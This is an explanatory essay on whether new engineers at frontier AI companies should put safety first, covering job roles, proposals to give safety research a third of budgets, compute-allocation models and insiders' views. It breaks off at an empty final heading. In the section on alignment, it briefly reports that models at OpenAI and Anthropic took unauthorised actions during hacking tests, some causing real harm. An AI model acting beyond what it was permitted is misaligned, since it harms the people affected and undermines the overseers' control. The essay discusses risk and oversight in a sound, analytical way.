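# Should Young Engineers at AI Companies Put Safety First, and Can Their Choices Slow AI Development?

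## The jobs on offer and the advice young engineers are given

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and "agents", programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They recruit people at the very start of their careers and pay them very well. They also employ many people who believe that AI could do enormous harm, either because someone misuses it or because humans lose control of it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity once it far exceeds human abilities, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026). Graduates with an offer therefore get conflicting advice. Some people tell them to join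 and make the systems safer, while others tell them to demand that the company spend far more on safety, to stay away, or simply to take the job.

### What engineers do there

Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* advertises a job in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The salary is £250,000 to £435,000. The engineer keeps training runs going, finds faults in anything from the chips to the learning process, answers alarms during launches, and runs experiments to reduce "step time", the time the machines take to make each of the many small updates to the model. If an engineer cuts step time by a tenth, a 100-day run ends after 90 days, or the company uses the ten days for more training.

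Few jobs affect the speed of AI development more directly than those in scaling. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised August 2024), staff at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours judge that scaling (larger models, more data, more processing power) does the most to speed up the arrival of AI that could transform society.

After pretraining, a model goes through a second round of training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra* advertises a job on the team that does this for the agents OpenAI sells. The engineer keeps the runs "fast, reliable, and unblocked". The pay is $295,000 to $445,000 plus equity, meaning company shares or options, which an employee usually earns only by staying for a set time. 80,000 Hours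 rated work at this stage as less likely to speed up development because it expected scale, data and better algorithms to drive the next generation of models. That rating is probably out of date, since it predates o1, the earliest model the OpenAI team lists as its work, and the team's duties now include "scaling the final run". An engineer who chooses later training because it seems less likely to speed up development would need to check whether that is still true.

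Both stages need compute, the processing power that companies use to train, test and run their models. It comes from data centres full of specialised chips, along with the networks, storage and scheduling software that make the chips work as one machine. An engineer in OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Compute Infrastructure* role ($230,000 to $405,000 plus equity) might bring a new supercomputer into service or find out why a training job runs slowly. OpenAI tells applicants that small improvements at this scale "can compound into meaningful research velocity". Every research team shares the machines, so improvements help all of them, including the safety teams.

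Product engineers affect the pace of AI development indirectly. The team in OpenAI's *Software Engineer, ChatGPT Infrastructure* listing builds the platforms that other teams use to ship changes to ChatGPT. This work doesn't make models more capable, but a better product attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for the next training run. 80,000 Hours applies the same reasoning to sales, recruitment, fundraising and communications, and concludes that the vast majority of jobs at these companies mainly help the company succeed and so bring powerful AI sooner.

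Security jobs are harder to classify. Security engineers protect, among other things, the model weights, which are the numbers that training produces. A thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Infrastructure Security* job ($266,000 to $445,000 plus equity) involves login systems, key management and barriers between networks. 80,000 Hours guesses that this work does good regardless of how responsible the employer is. But OpenAI also expects these engineers to help in "enabling rapid model training and deployment without compromising protection".

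Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Researchers on OpenAI's agent safety team, for example, turn real failures into training signals that teach agents to avoid similar incidents, measure whether the fix worked, and build oversight that stops harmful actions "while preserving useful autonomy". Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Anthropic's pretraining engineers do this when they change the training code so a model can handle longer documents.

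Alignment is a branch of safety research that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend. OpenAI's job advert *Researcher, Alignment* is for a team that looks for ways to make a model follow human intent even when the stakes are high or someone is trying to trick it. Alignment failures have already happened. Fortune (2026) reported in September that models at both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions during tests of their hacking ability, and that some of these actions caused, or could have caused, real harm.

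The same work often advances both safety and capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers like the ones they prefer. Researchers widely regard this as an alignment technique, but it also made chatbots far easier to sell, and 80,000 Hours accepts that it arguably sped up the whole field. A job title with "safety" in it is therefore weak evidence that the work does more for safety than for capabilities.

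Anthropic wants its pretraining engineers to have trained large language models already, or to know the software and hardware deeply. OpenAI's *Emerging Talent* programme offers full-time jobs in research, applied engineering and product to people with zero to three years of experience. OpenAI's early-career *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* cohort offered a salary of $295,000 plus equity, while its *Software Engineer, Applied Emerging Talent (2026)* job, a product post, offered $170,000 plus equity. OpenAI has since closed both to applications. Its agent safety team does not require earlier experience of safety or alignment work, but it does want people who understand frontier model research.

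### Why the companies hurry

Training is expensive, so the companies need revenue, and in 2026 demand exceeded their plans. Anthropic had built capacity for tenfold growth in a year, but Clubic reported in May 2026, in "'It surprised us'", that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put first-quarter growth in revenue and usage at about 80-fold on an annualised basis. Investors want that growth to continue, and Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing in September to list their shares on the Nasdaq exchange. Hinton told Rogelberg that short-term profit drives the owners of AI companies, while researchers mostly follow their curiosity. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter saying that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow"; the blogger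 Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers added that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. That could start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same, and a company that expects this has an obvious reason to want to be first. Some leaders also hurry on principle. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, told Fortune (2026) in January that OpenAI and Anthropic think they must stay at the frontier to do any good with AI. A similar argument about countries is that the United States must build advanced AI before China does. Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published in October 2026, rejects that argument because in his view neither country is ready to build such systems safely. After the hacking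 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic did take steps to pause some training, but Fortune reported in September that they were working on more powerful models at the same time.

### Two questions, four answers

The advice that young engineers hear usually bundles two claims together, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different ones.

One claim is about whether safety research should get a significant share of a company's staff, budget or compute. These shares can differ widely, since a company might employ many safety researchers but give them few chips. The other claim is about whether one person can change the pace of AI development by taking or turning down a job.

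The second claim depends on two ideas common in this debate. One is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. Hinton applied it to his whole career in a 2025 interview, TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. "If I hadn't ..." he said, adding that he therefore did not feel very guilty. His estimate is a guess, and he has an interest in believing it. But if it is even roughly right for one of the founders of the field, the delay from losing a first-year engineer must be very small.

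Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. If an engineer would bring a new model forward by three days, and the runner-up for the job would bring it forward by two, the engineer's counterfactual impact is the difference, one day (the numbers are invented). 80,000 Hours considers this a weak excuse for harmful work. It argues that the company chose the engineer over the runner-up for a reason, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the company is short of good people, in which case each recruit adds to the total work done.

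Four answers to the graduate are in circulation:

- Demand that far more of the companies' resources go to safety, as Hinton does when he calls for "comparable resources" for safety and for development.
- Join a company and work on safety there, which 80,000 Hours considers the best option for some of its readers.
- Refuse the job, or leave it, as Bengio urges and as Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on training new models at Anthropic, did in September 2026.
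- Take the job and give safety no special priority, a position close to that of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, who dismisses Hinton's estimate of the risk as unscientific.

Each of these positions is more complicated than a one-line summary suggests. 80,000 Hours sums up its own recommendation as "it's complicated". The recommendation covers a limited set of jobs in safety research, governance and security, and it tells readers to avoid most others unless they trust the company's leadership enough to want it to succeed. Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all insiders' access to information and resources. Huang was responding to Hinton rather than giving careers advice. According to a Bengali report on Hinton in Ajker Patrika (2026), Huang called predictions like Hinton's harmful in an interview with the podcaster Ezra Klein. If Huang is right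 about the risk, though, an engineer has little reason to treat safety as anything more than ordinary good engineering.

A person can accept the usual advice to put safety first and reject the idea that an engineer's choices can slow AI development. The clearest case is Joe Rogero, in *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. When software engineers ask him whether they should work at a frontier company, he always says no, because he thinks that capabilities research hastens human extinction without a reliable method of alignment. Yet he finds it "straightforwardly true" that nobody who enters the field now will be in a position to slow development from inside a company. He argues that a recruit would add to a harmful enterprise and could do more good elsewhere, chiefly in policy, but he does not expect a recruit's absence to hold the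 company back.

Hinton combined the two claims differently in 2023. He called a pause in AI development "utterly unrealistic", Fortune (2023) reported, because China would carry on if the United States stopped. In the same week he argued that safety should receive resources comparable to those for development. His complaint was that too few people worked on safety. In Web Summit's *Godfather of AI*, he spoke of 99 very smart people improving AI for every one working out how to stop it from taking over. An engineer who agreed with him then could have pressed an employer for a larger safety team without expecting to slow the industry. His tone has since hardened. In Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, from November 2026, he says it would be "foolish to keep developing these things" until people understand how to live with them. Someone can hold that view while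 still doubting that development will stop.

An engineer might instead believe that individual work does change the pace of AI development but see no merit in slowing it down. 80,000 Hours describes one argument for this position, the "hardware overhang". If research slows while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, later progress may come in a sudden jump and leave less time to adapt. On this view, faster work now could be safer. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously but still thinks it reasonable, as a rule of thumb, to avoid work that mainly speeds up AI development.

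An engineer could also improve the outcome without changing the pace of AI development. In *Given the above, are there any lines of reasoning*, a reply to Rogero on the forum LessWrong, a reader supposes that the companies have a 20% chance of building a superhuman AI that does what people intend. The reader argues that a recruit who raised that to 20.01% would have achieved something incredible for one person, even if the AI arrived on the same day. Nobody could measure a change that small, so the argument depends on confidence that the recruit would raise the odds rather than lower them.

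## The case for giving safety a large share of resources

If one recruit could raise the odds of a good outcome by a hundredth of a percentage point, a few thousand recruits with plenty of chips should raise them much more. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have argued since 2023 for an effort on roughly that scale. Their argument is about how companies and governments divide money, staff and compute.

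### How the demand grew to one third

*The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) quotes the May 2023 post in which Hinton, who had just left Google, asked for comparable resources for safety. In the same post, he wrote that people should keep developing AI because its possible benefits were so great. His remark about 99 very smart people for every one working on safety was a figure of speech, and he concluded only that "maybe you want it more balanced." He was more definite about what the extra people should do. According to Web Summit, he wanted them to run experiments on how AI goes wrong, and on whether and how it tries to get control, while it is still less intelligent than they are.

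*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, October 2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio and Hinton's 23 co-authors included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

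They argue that developers can make models more capable by training bigger ones on more computing power, but that the safety problems probably won't go away as models improve, and some may get worse. For example, a more capable model is better at producing convincing false answers. Researchers have also done little work on many of these problems, so some progress may still be easy. If the work comes too late, a developer has to choose between building an unsafe system and falling behind a less careful rival. Bengio and colleagues think that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early.

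The third covers much more than alignment, including tests for dangerous abilities, methods for understanding what happens inside a model, defences against criminals who use AI, and work to reduce bias. A company could therefore meet the target with a fairly small alignment team. Bengio and colleagues call a third "comparable" to spending on capabilities, a loose description of a one-to-two ratio, and they give no calculation to support a third over a fifth or a half. They seem to use the number to mean "far more than now". Jan Brauner, one of the co-authors, told the University of Oxford (2024) that the AI world was pushing capabilities "with safety and ethics as an afterthought".

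In 2024, Hinton wanted companies to spend 20% to 30% of their computing resources on studying how AI might escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*. This is a smaller share than a third, but its purpose is narrower, so it may well be the more demanding request. He doubted that any company would do it alone, but added, "I'm not sure they would object if all of them had to do it."

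By 2026 Hinton was talking less about percentages and more about regulators. In NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, he still wanted "a lot of money" to go into finding out whether people can create AIs that will always like humans more than they like themselves. But he also complained that companies say they want regulation and then oppose any particular rule. In Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’*, he proposed that AI companies should have to convince a regulator that a product is safe before they release it, as drug companies do, and noted that getting a new drug approved takes about a billion dollars' worth of work. Such a rule would set the evidence a company must produce rather than the amount it must spend, and the cost might be more than a third of its budget or much less. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing’* reported his view that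 people are still in control and may be able to manage the risk, though "it'll only work if we put a big effort into it".

Bengio's position has moved further. In October 2026 he advised people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. That advice is hard to reconcile with the 2023 proposal, under which those companies would need many more safety researchers. The two are compatible if much of the new money goes to universities and public institutes, and the proposal did address public funders as well as companies.

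### Why a company would choose less than society wants

A small model shows what one has to believe for a third to be the right share. It is only an illustration. Let *s* be the share of a research budget that goes to safety, so that 1 − *s* goes to capabilities, and suppose the benefit to society is

*a*·ln(*s*) + *b*·ln(1 − *s*).

The numbers *a* and *b* represent how much safety research and capabilities research matter. The logarithms (ln) capture diminishing returns, because each doubling of a budget adds the same benefit as the last. At the best share, moving a dollar from capabilities to safety adds as much benefit as it removes. The rate of gain is *a*/*s* and the rate of loss is *b*/(1 − *s*), so the best share is *s* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

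A share of one third therefore assumes that *a*/*b* = 1/2, meaning that doubling the safety budget is worth half as much as doubling the capabilities budget. An equal split would be right only if the two mattered equally, so people can support the proposal even if they think safety matters less than progress.

Suppose a company bears only a tenth of the harm its systems might do. This is plausible because a catastrophe would fall mostly on people who neither own the company nor buy from it, and the owners can lose no more than they invested. The company replaces *a* with *a*/10, and its best share drops from 33% to about 5%. Its managers could agree with Bengio and Hinton about the danger, calculate correctly, and still spend only about a seventh of what society would choose. This is the economic reason for Hinton's view that governments have to step in. Competition makes the problem worse,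 because a company that fears falling behind will put a higher value on *b* than society does.

A company can do well without choosing the exact best fraction. If *a*/*b* is 1/2, a company that spends 20% or 50% of its resources on safety does nearly as well as one that spends a third. A company that spends 5% falls short of the best result by about eight times as much as one that spends 20%. So on these assumptions, Hinton's 20% to 30% and the one-third proposal would give similar results.

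The formula can't settle whether safety research deserves any money, because it assumes that some should be spent. The logarithm of a number close to zero is a large negative number, so the best share is never zero, however small *a* is. Someone who thinks the risk is imaginary, as Jensen Huang of Nvidia more or less does, would choose a tiny *a* and get a tiny share. Huang and Hinton disagree about the value of *a*, which the formula does not determine.

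Real companies also need their chips to serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a preprint by an economist, models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers over 18 months, from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts at everything. With a starting split of 50% for capabilities, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, the chance that humans lose control of AI is 75%. If customers give up enough compute to raise safety's share to about 15%, that chance falls to 58%. If they make the same overall sacrifice but the company does most of the safety work early, it falls to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the early plan lowers it to 14%.

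These figures are not forecasts, because Gan assumed the starting split and took the 75% and other judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that itself wants a minimum compute share for safety. The model is more useful for seeing what giving safety a third of research compute would involve. Gan starts with 45% of all compute going to customers, 50% to capabilities research and 5% to safety. Safety could reach a third of research compute by taking 20 percentage points from customers, which would give it 25% of all compute, or by taking about 13 points from capabilities research, which would give it about 18%. By Gan's formula for the pace of research, the second option would delay the end of the 18-month period by a little under two months.

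Whether extra compute for safety should come from capabilities research depends on how much compute that research already uses. Gan finds that when it uses more than about 64% of the total, slowing it costs less than taking the compute from other uses. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, so extra safety compute there should probably come from capabilities research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

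### What safety gets now

The companies publish very little about what share of their resources goes to safety. The best figure for staff comes from the business intelligence firm Glass.ai, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for a 2026 Bloomberg opinion column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* For compute, The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports Anthropic's own figures for a sample week in July 2026.

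| Measure | Share for safety | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | About 3% (373 of more than 11,000) | Glass.ai's search, in Mint |
| AI publications | 1% to 3% | Estimates that Bengio and colleagues cited in 2023 |
| Anthropic's compute for AI research and development | 6% | One week in July, in The Indian Express |
| Anthropic's compute for research that AI systems drive | 12% | The same week |
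| Anthropic's spending on safety research | No figure | Draft prospectus, in The Indian Express |

The staff count could be wrong in either direction. Glass.ai inflated it by including temporary fellows and outsiders who report bugs for a reward, but it also must have missed people whose profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told the columnist that the estimates were too low, and Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" its safety staff because safety work runs through all its key teams. None of them offered a better number. But for safety staff to make up a third of the workforce, the true number would have to be ten times the count. Because the proposal is about research budgets, it is fairer to compare safety staff with research and engineering staff alone. If those are only half of the 11,000, the true number would still have to be five times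 the count.

Publications are a poor guide to what AI companies do. The estimate is at least three years old and covers the whole research field, and much of frontier companies' work never appears in a journal.

Anthropic's 6% is the most direct measurement, but it's imprecise. Gan notes that it rests on best-effort labels for a single week, and that the company plans its compute as one pool rather than by individual task. It also covers only research compute, so safety's share of the company's total compute must be lower. The 12% for AI-driven research suggests that safety researchers delegate relatively more of their work to AI systems than their colleagues do. If AI takes over more of the research, safety's overall share could therefore rise without any decision to raise it. Under the formula above, 6% is equally consistent with a company that accepts the reasoning behind one third but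 bears only about an eighth of the harm, and with one that bears all of the harm but thinks safety research is an eighth as valuable.

Even a small share of an AI company's spending can be a large sum. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. If the July week was typical, safety research used at most 6% of that, or about $540 million, which few universities or charities could match. But spending on everything else is growing just as fast, so safety budgets have to keep growing quickly to hold their share. Hinton told Zhao (2025) that the biggest change since he left Google was that "even more money and resources are being poured into AI".

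None of these measures includes time lost to delays. Anthropic discloses in its prospectus that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, and the delay may have cost it more than a year of safety salaries would. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, presumably because investors are reading.

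The definition of "safety" matters as much as the choice of measure. In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, more people than Glass.ai's estimate of the company's entire safety staff. Security clearly belongs in the total, because a stolen model could be misused. But paying customers want reliability anyway, and privacy, though important, has little to do with losing control of AI. The move might have doubled Anthropic's safety staff or barely changed it, depending on how the engineers were divided among the three areas.

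### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and pledged 20% of its compute to the team's work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, led the team. Mint reports that within a year both had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. It also reports that the company dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement.

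Hinton blamed a fight over resources. He told BNN Bloomberg that people like Sutskever wanted significant resources for safety, while people interested in profits, like chief executive Sam Altman, "didn't want to spend too many resources on that". This is a hostile account from someone who never worked at OpenAI.

OpenAI's promise was weaker than it sounded, even before the team fell apart. As Gan describes it, the company promised 20% of the compute it had secured *to date*, spread over four years. That amount is fixed, so its share of the total shrinks quickly as the company adds compute. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose fourfold between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If a company growing like that set aside a fifth of its compute, the same chips would make up about a twentieth of the total a year later. An engineer who hears a similar promise today should ask whether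 the percentage applies to the current stock or to whatever the company owns each year, and who would notice if the chips were used for other work.

### Labels, ideas and budgets

A common objection to a quota is that companies would meet it by relabeling existing work. A team that makes a chatbot follow instructions better could call its work alignment, and a team that keeps the service running could call its work safety. Real safety work can also speed up capabilities, so even accurate labels don't guarantee that the quota has its intended effect.

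Outside auditors could catch some of this. Gan cites research on how cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capabilities research is harder, but may still be worth attempting. Gan compared the mistakes a regulator might make by fixing safety's share of compute before knowing how safety research works. In the main case, learning whether safety work also advanced capabilities removed up to 5.9 percentage points of avoidable risk, while learning whether safety research was unproductive removed none. The White House Accord of September 2026, which six AI and chip companies signed, provides for independent auditors but sets no compute share for safety, so the auditors currently have no quota to check.

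Hinton's drug-style approval avoids most of the labelling problem, because a regulator who wants proof that a product is safe can ignore how the company labelled the work. Bengio and colleagues also ask for "safety cases", in which a developer sets out the dangers of a system and gives evidence, open to challenge, that it will stay within agreed limits. Such a rule could still fail if the tests are bad, and Bengio and colleagues concede that tests can reveal dangerous abilities but can't reliably rule them out. A minimum share might be a useful backstop until the tests improve.

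A more serious worry is that safety research could have more money than good ideas to spend it on. The argument for a third undermines itself here, because if more computing power doesn't help solve safety problems the way it improves capabilities, giving safety researchers five times as many chips may not achieve much. Bengio and colleagues admit that they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time, and Anthropic itself told investors that the returns on its safety research are unclear. Small teams can also do remarkable work. Mint points out that roughly a dozen of DeepMind's about 4,000 people did most of the protein research that won a Nobel Prize.

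The formula can easily account for this. If researchers run out of useful projects once safety has 15% of the budget, the best share is 15%, and spending the rest of the third on safety is wasteful. In Gan's model, if nobody learns anything from safety research, moving compute to it from capabilities research even increases the danger, because slower progress exposes people for longer to each generation of risky models.

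But this is a weak reason to settle on 3% or 6%, because nobody has tried a third at a frontier company and seen the ideas run out. Gan's model assumes steep diminishing returns (doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth), and the extra compute still lowers the risk. Hinton wants experiments on models slightly less intelligent than people, which use a lot of compute and can't be run until those models exist. Some of the money could also be paid only for results. Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments offer prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to pay for a solution once someone produces it. Companies should probably raise the share in steps and check how much each increase helps, which requires them to publish much more than they do now.

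The last objection is that a junior engineer doesn't set budgets. This is true, and at some companies it will stay true however senior the engineer becomes. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares. A new recruit who demands that a third of the budget go to safety will not get it.

A recruit does decide where one person's work goes, and the formula can be used to estimate how much that choice matters. If safety has about 3% of the staff, as Glass.ai's count suggests, one more person would enlarge the safety group by 1 in 373 or the rest of the company by about 1 in 10,600, so the proportional increase is about 28 times larger in safety. Under the one-third proposal, a given percentage increase in safety is half as valuable as the same increase in everything else, so one extra safety researcher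 is worth about 14 extra people in other jobs. This advantage shrinks as the safety share grows and disappears when it reaches a third. It also depends on the new hire being about as useful as the 373 people already there, and a graduate who takes up much of a senior researcher's time may not be, at least in the first year.

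## The case for joining a company to work on safety

An extra safety researcher may be worth a great deal, but that person could also work at a university, a nonprofit or a government institute. So the case for joining a frontier AI company also requires that some people can reduce risk there in ways they couldn't from outside. Many people who make this case think the companies are building something that could kill everyone. Several of them also work for or have close ties to one of the companies.

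### The advice from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours reached its mixed verdict after three surveys of people it considers experts. The jobs it favours include safety research, governance, security, and designing the policies a company should follow as its models become more dangerous. Each of these addresses a specific cause of catastrophe, such as the theft of a powerful model, so the group thinks a person in one of these jobs can lower the risk even if the employer as a whole raises it.

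Insiders can use stronger models, more compute and better experimental tools than most outsiders, and they work with skilled colleagues. Someone who writes a safety policy inside a company can also talk to the people who will have to follow it.

80,000 Hours recommends avoiding most other jobs, except support work that mainly helps safety, such as coordinating between a safety team and the rest of the company.

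80,000 Hours thinks career capital can matter more than direct impact for a graduate. Career capital means the skills, contacts, reputation and savings that let a person do more later. A junior employee achieves little at first and has decades to use what the job teaches. But this argument could also justify taking a job in capabilities research to build skills. One of the group's anonymous advisers defended doing so by arguing that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the field. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to excuse unethical acts. It generally advises readers to try hard to build their skills elsewhere, though it doesn't rule out taking a capabilities job.

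Its recommendation comes with conditions:

- **The company** should acknowledge the risks and have teams working on them. Applicants should look for costly evidence, such as large expenditures, because statements are cheap and employees tend to believe in their employer.
- **The person** should understand the risks well, keep questioning the value of the work, handle secrets carefully and be less sensitive than most people to money and social pressure.
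- **Quitting** should remain a real option, which means having savings and friends outside the company. Employees should also notice if the job changes. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety jobs try out for other roles.

An employee might also act as part of the company's "conscience" by complaining, blowing the whistle or resigning. 80,000 Hours says this often won't make a difference and could backfire, so it shouldn't be a major reason to join. It also thinks criticism is far more persuasive from someone who is very good at the job, which most people are not in their first year.

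The group last substantially revised this review in August 2024. Its conditions are less dated than its judgments about particular companies, so a graduate in late 2026 would have to compare employers again.

80,000 Hours' newer advice is more urgent. Its 2026 guide, *What should you do next?*, tells people who work at a frontier company, or soon will, that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, once OpenAI's governance lead, became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*. Leung and Kokotajlo did this work after leaving OpenAI, so their examples are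 better evidence for spending some time at a company than for making a career there.

80,000 Hours has its own tie to Anthropic. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. 80,000 Hours discloses this, and its warnings apply to Anthropic as well as to its rivals.

### Joining a company that might cause the catastrophe

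Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy studying the risks of AI. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future, and he thinks Anthropic could be the company responsible. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the current plan is to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem in time.

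He begins by distinguishing what the world should do from what one person should do. In a wiser world, he says, nobody would allow any company to build superintelligence yet. But no such restraint exists, and some developers would carry on whatever Anthropic did. So he doesn't think it follows that Anthropic should shut down alone, let alone that people who care about safety should refuse to work there.

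Carlsmith also tentatively concludes that Anthropic does more good than harm. A frontier company can study its own most advanced models, publish evidence of danger, set a good example and support regulation. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that the benefits outweigh the harm of its contribution to the AI race. He is less sure of this than he would like to be. He is also wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when doing so would cripple its business, which is when it might matter most.

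Someone who joins an organisation usually strengthens whatever it already does, so joining a harmful one usually does harm. Carlsmith argues that a person can be an exception if their own work pushes in a better direction. He says he knows safety researchers who do good at institutions he trusts much less than Anthropic. If he is right, an applicant can think the employer is harmful and still take the job.

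Carlsmith and Joe Rogero disagree mainly on this point, since Rogero tells every software engineer who seeks his advice to stay away. Carlsmith's test is more accurate in principle because it depends on what the person will actually do, but it is also easier to abuse. Nearly anyone can describe their own job as the exception, and a new employee may not know for a year or more whether the description was true.

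Some people accept all this but think only stopping or slowing AI is worth working on, which they believe is easier from outside the companies. Carlsmith supports slowing AI but points out that a pause is useful largely because it gives people time to learn how to make AI safe, so someone has to do that research too. He adds that companies can help bring about restraint, for instance by sharing credible evidence that their own systems are dangerous.

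Finally, he thinks his background suits this job, and after years of writing about AI companies from a distance, he wants to see how they work. He concedes that the job may matter less than it seems, because the greatest danger may come from AI systems that ignore even well-written instructions.

Carlsmith also negotiated terms for his public writing. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He would treat losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave. Few graduates could negotiate such terms, but they can ask about a company's publishing rules before they sign.

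He has accepted equity in Anthropic for now, and says that it and his new colleagues could distort his judgement. He showed his explanation to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, but it criticises the company so much that it is hard to read as publicity.

### Ten worried employees

Carlsmith joined the company he trusts most, but Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, has argued for having safety staff at the companies people trust least. Shlegeris talks constantly with researchers at frontier companies but doesn't work for one.

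Shlegeris imagines a company in a rush that occasionally mentions AI risk but doesn't take seriously the danger that its systems will pursue goals of their own. Ten employees who do take it seriously have little influence and can't set policy. But in many startups people do things without waiting for permission, so the ten could carry out safety work if it needed few resources and didn't get in anyone's way. Managers would find it easier to leave them alone than to fire them. Shlegeris thinks such a group could improve the situation substantially compared with having nobody, so he usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, depending on their skills.

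People with experience of large companies thought Shlegeris was too optimistic. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, replied that almost anything useful disturbs other people's work. Ten people working on safety would be 1% of a company with 1,000 researchers, and Shlegeris had suggested that they might get 3% of the compute. Shah guessed 0.3%, because a careless company would value their work less than other people's.

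At a company with Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026, Shah's guess of 0.3% would still be about $27 million in six months, and he agreed that people can do useful safety work with that share. He thought ten well-chosen employees might achieve something, but ten typical safety researchers probably wouldn't. Defenders of the idea accepted that some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. So the argument is strongest for experienced people who know how to get things done in an organisation.

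### What insiders know

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris tries to measure the value of inside information by comparing a job at a frontier company with a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise learn a certain number of months later. He asks how many months ahead the ball would have to see to be as useful as the job for someone trying to make AI go well, and his median guess is 2.5. Company employees he has asked gave similar answers, but nobody has done a proper survey.

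Shlegeris considers this a small advantage. Employees learn about new models early, but the companies now release them quickly. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before its release, and he doubts that the company could wait that long today. Employees also learn mainly about their own company, and they don't learn everything about it. He guesses that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outsider like him and the chief executive.

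In his view, the most useful inside knowledge is how companies handle safety problems in practice. It also helps to know how an organisation reacts to bad news and who will make good decisions under pressure. None of this is exactly secret, but it is hard to see from outside.

Shlegeris's estimate probably understates what a graduate would gain from working at a company. He already hears about the industry through gossip and friends at several companies. A new graduate may have neither source, and so would learn more from the same job. The estimate also leaves out other benefits, such as using the company's newest models for research.

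Shlegeris expects competition to shrink this advantage in the near term, because companies will have to release models sooner. Later, one company might pull ahead by using AI to speed up its own research. It would then have less reason to release its best models, and outsiders could fall further behind at a time when two months of progress matters much more than it does now. Anyone who wants to work at such a company by then may have to join much earlier, when the benefit looks modest.

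### What a company can do that others can't

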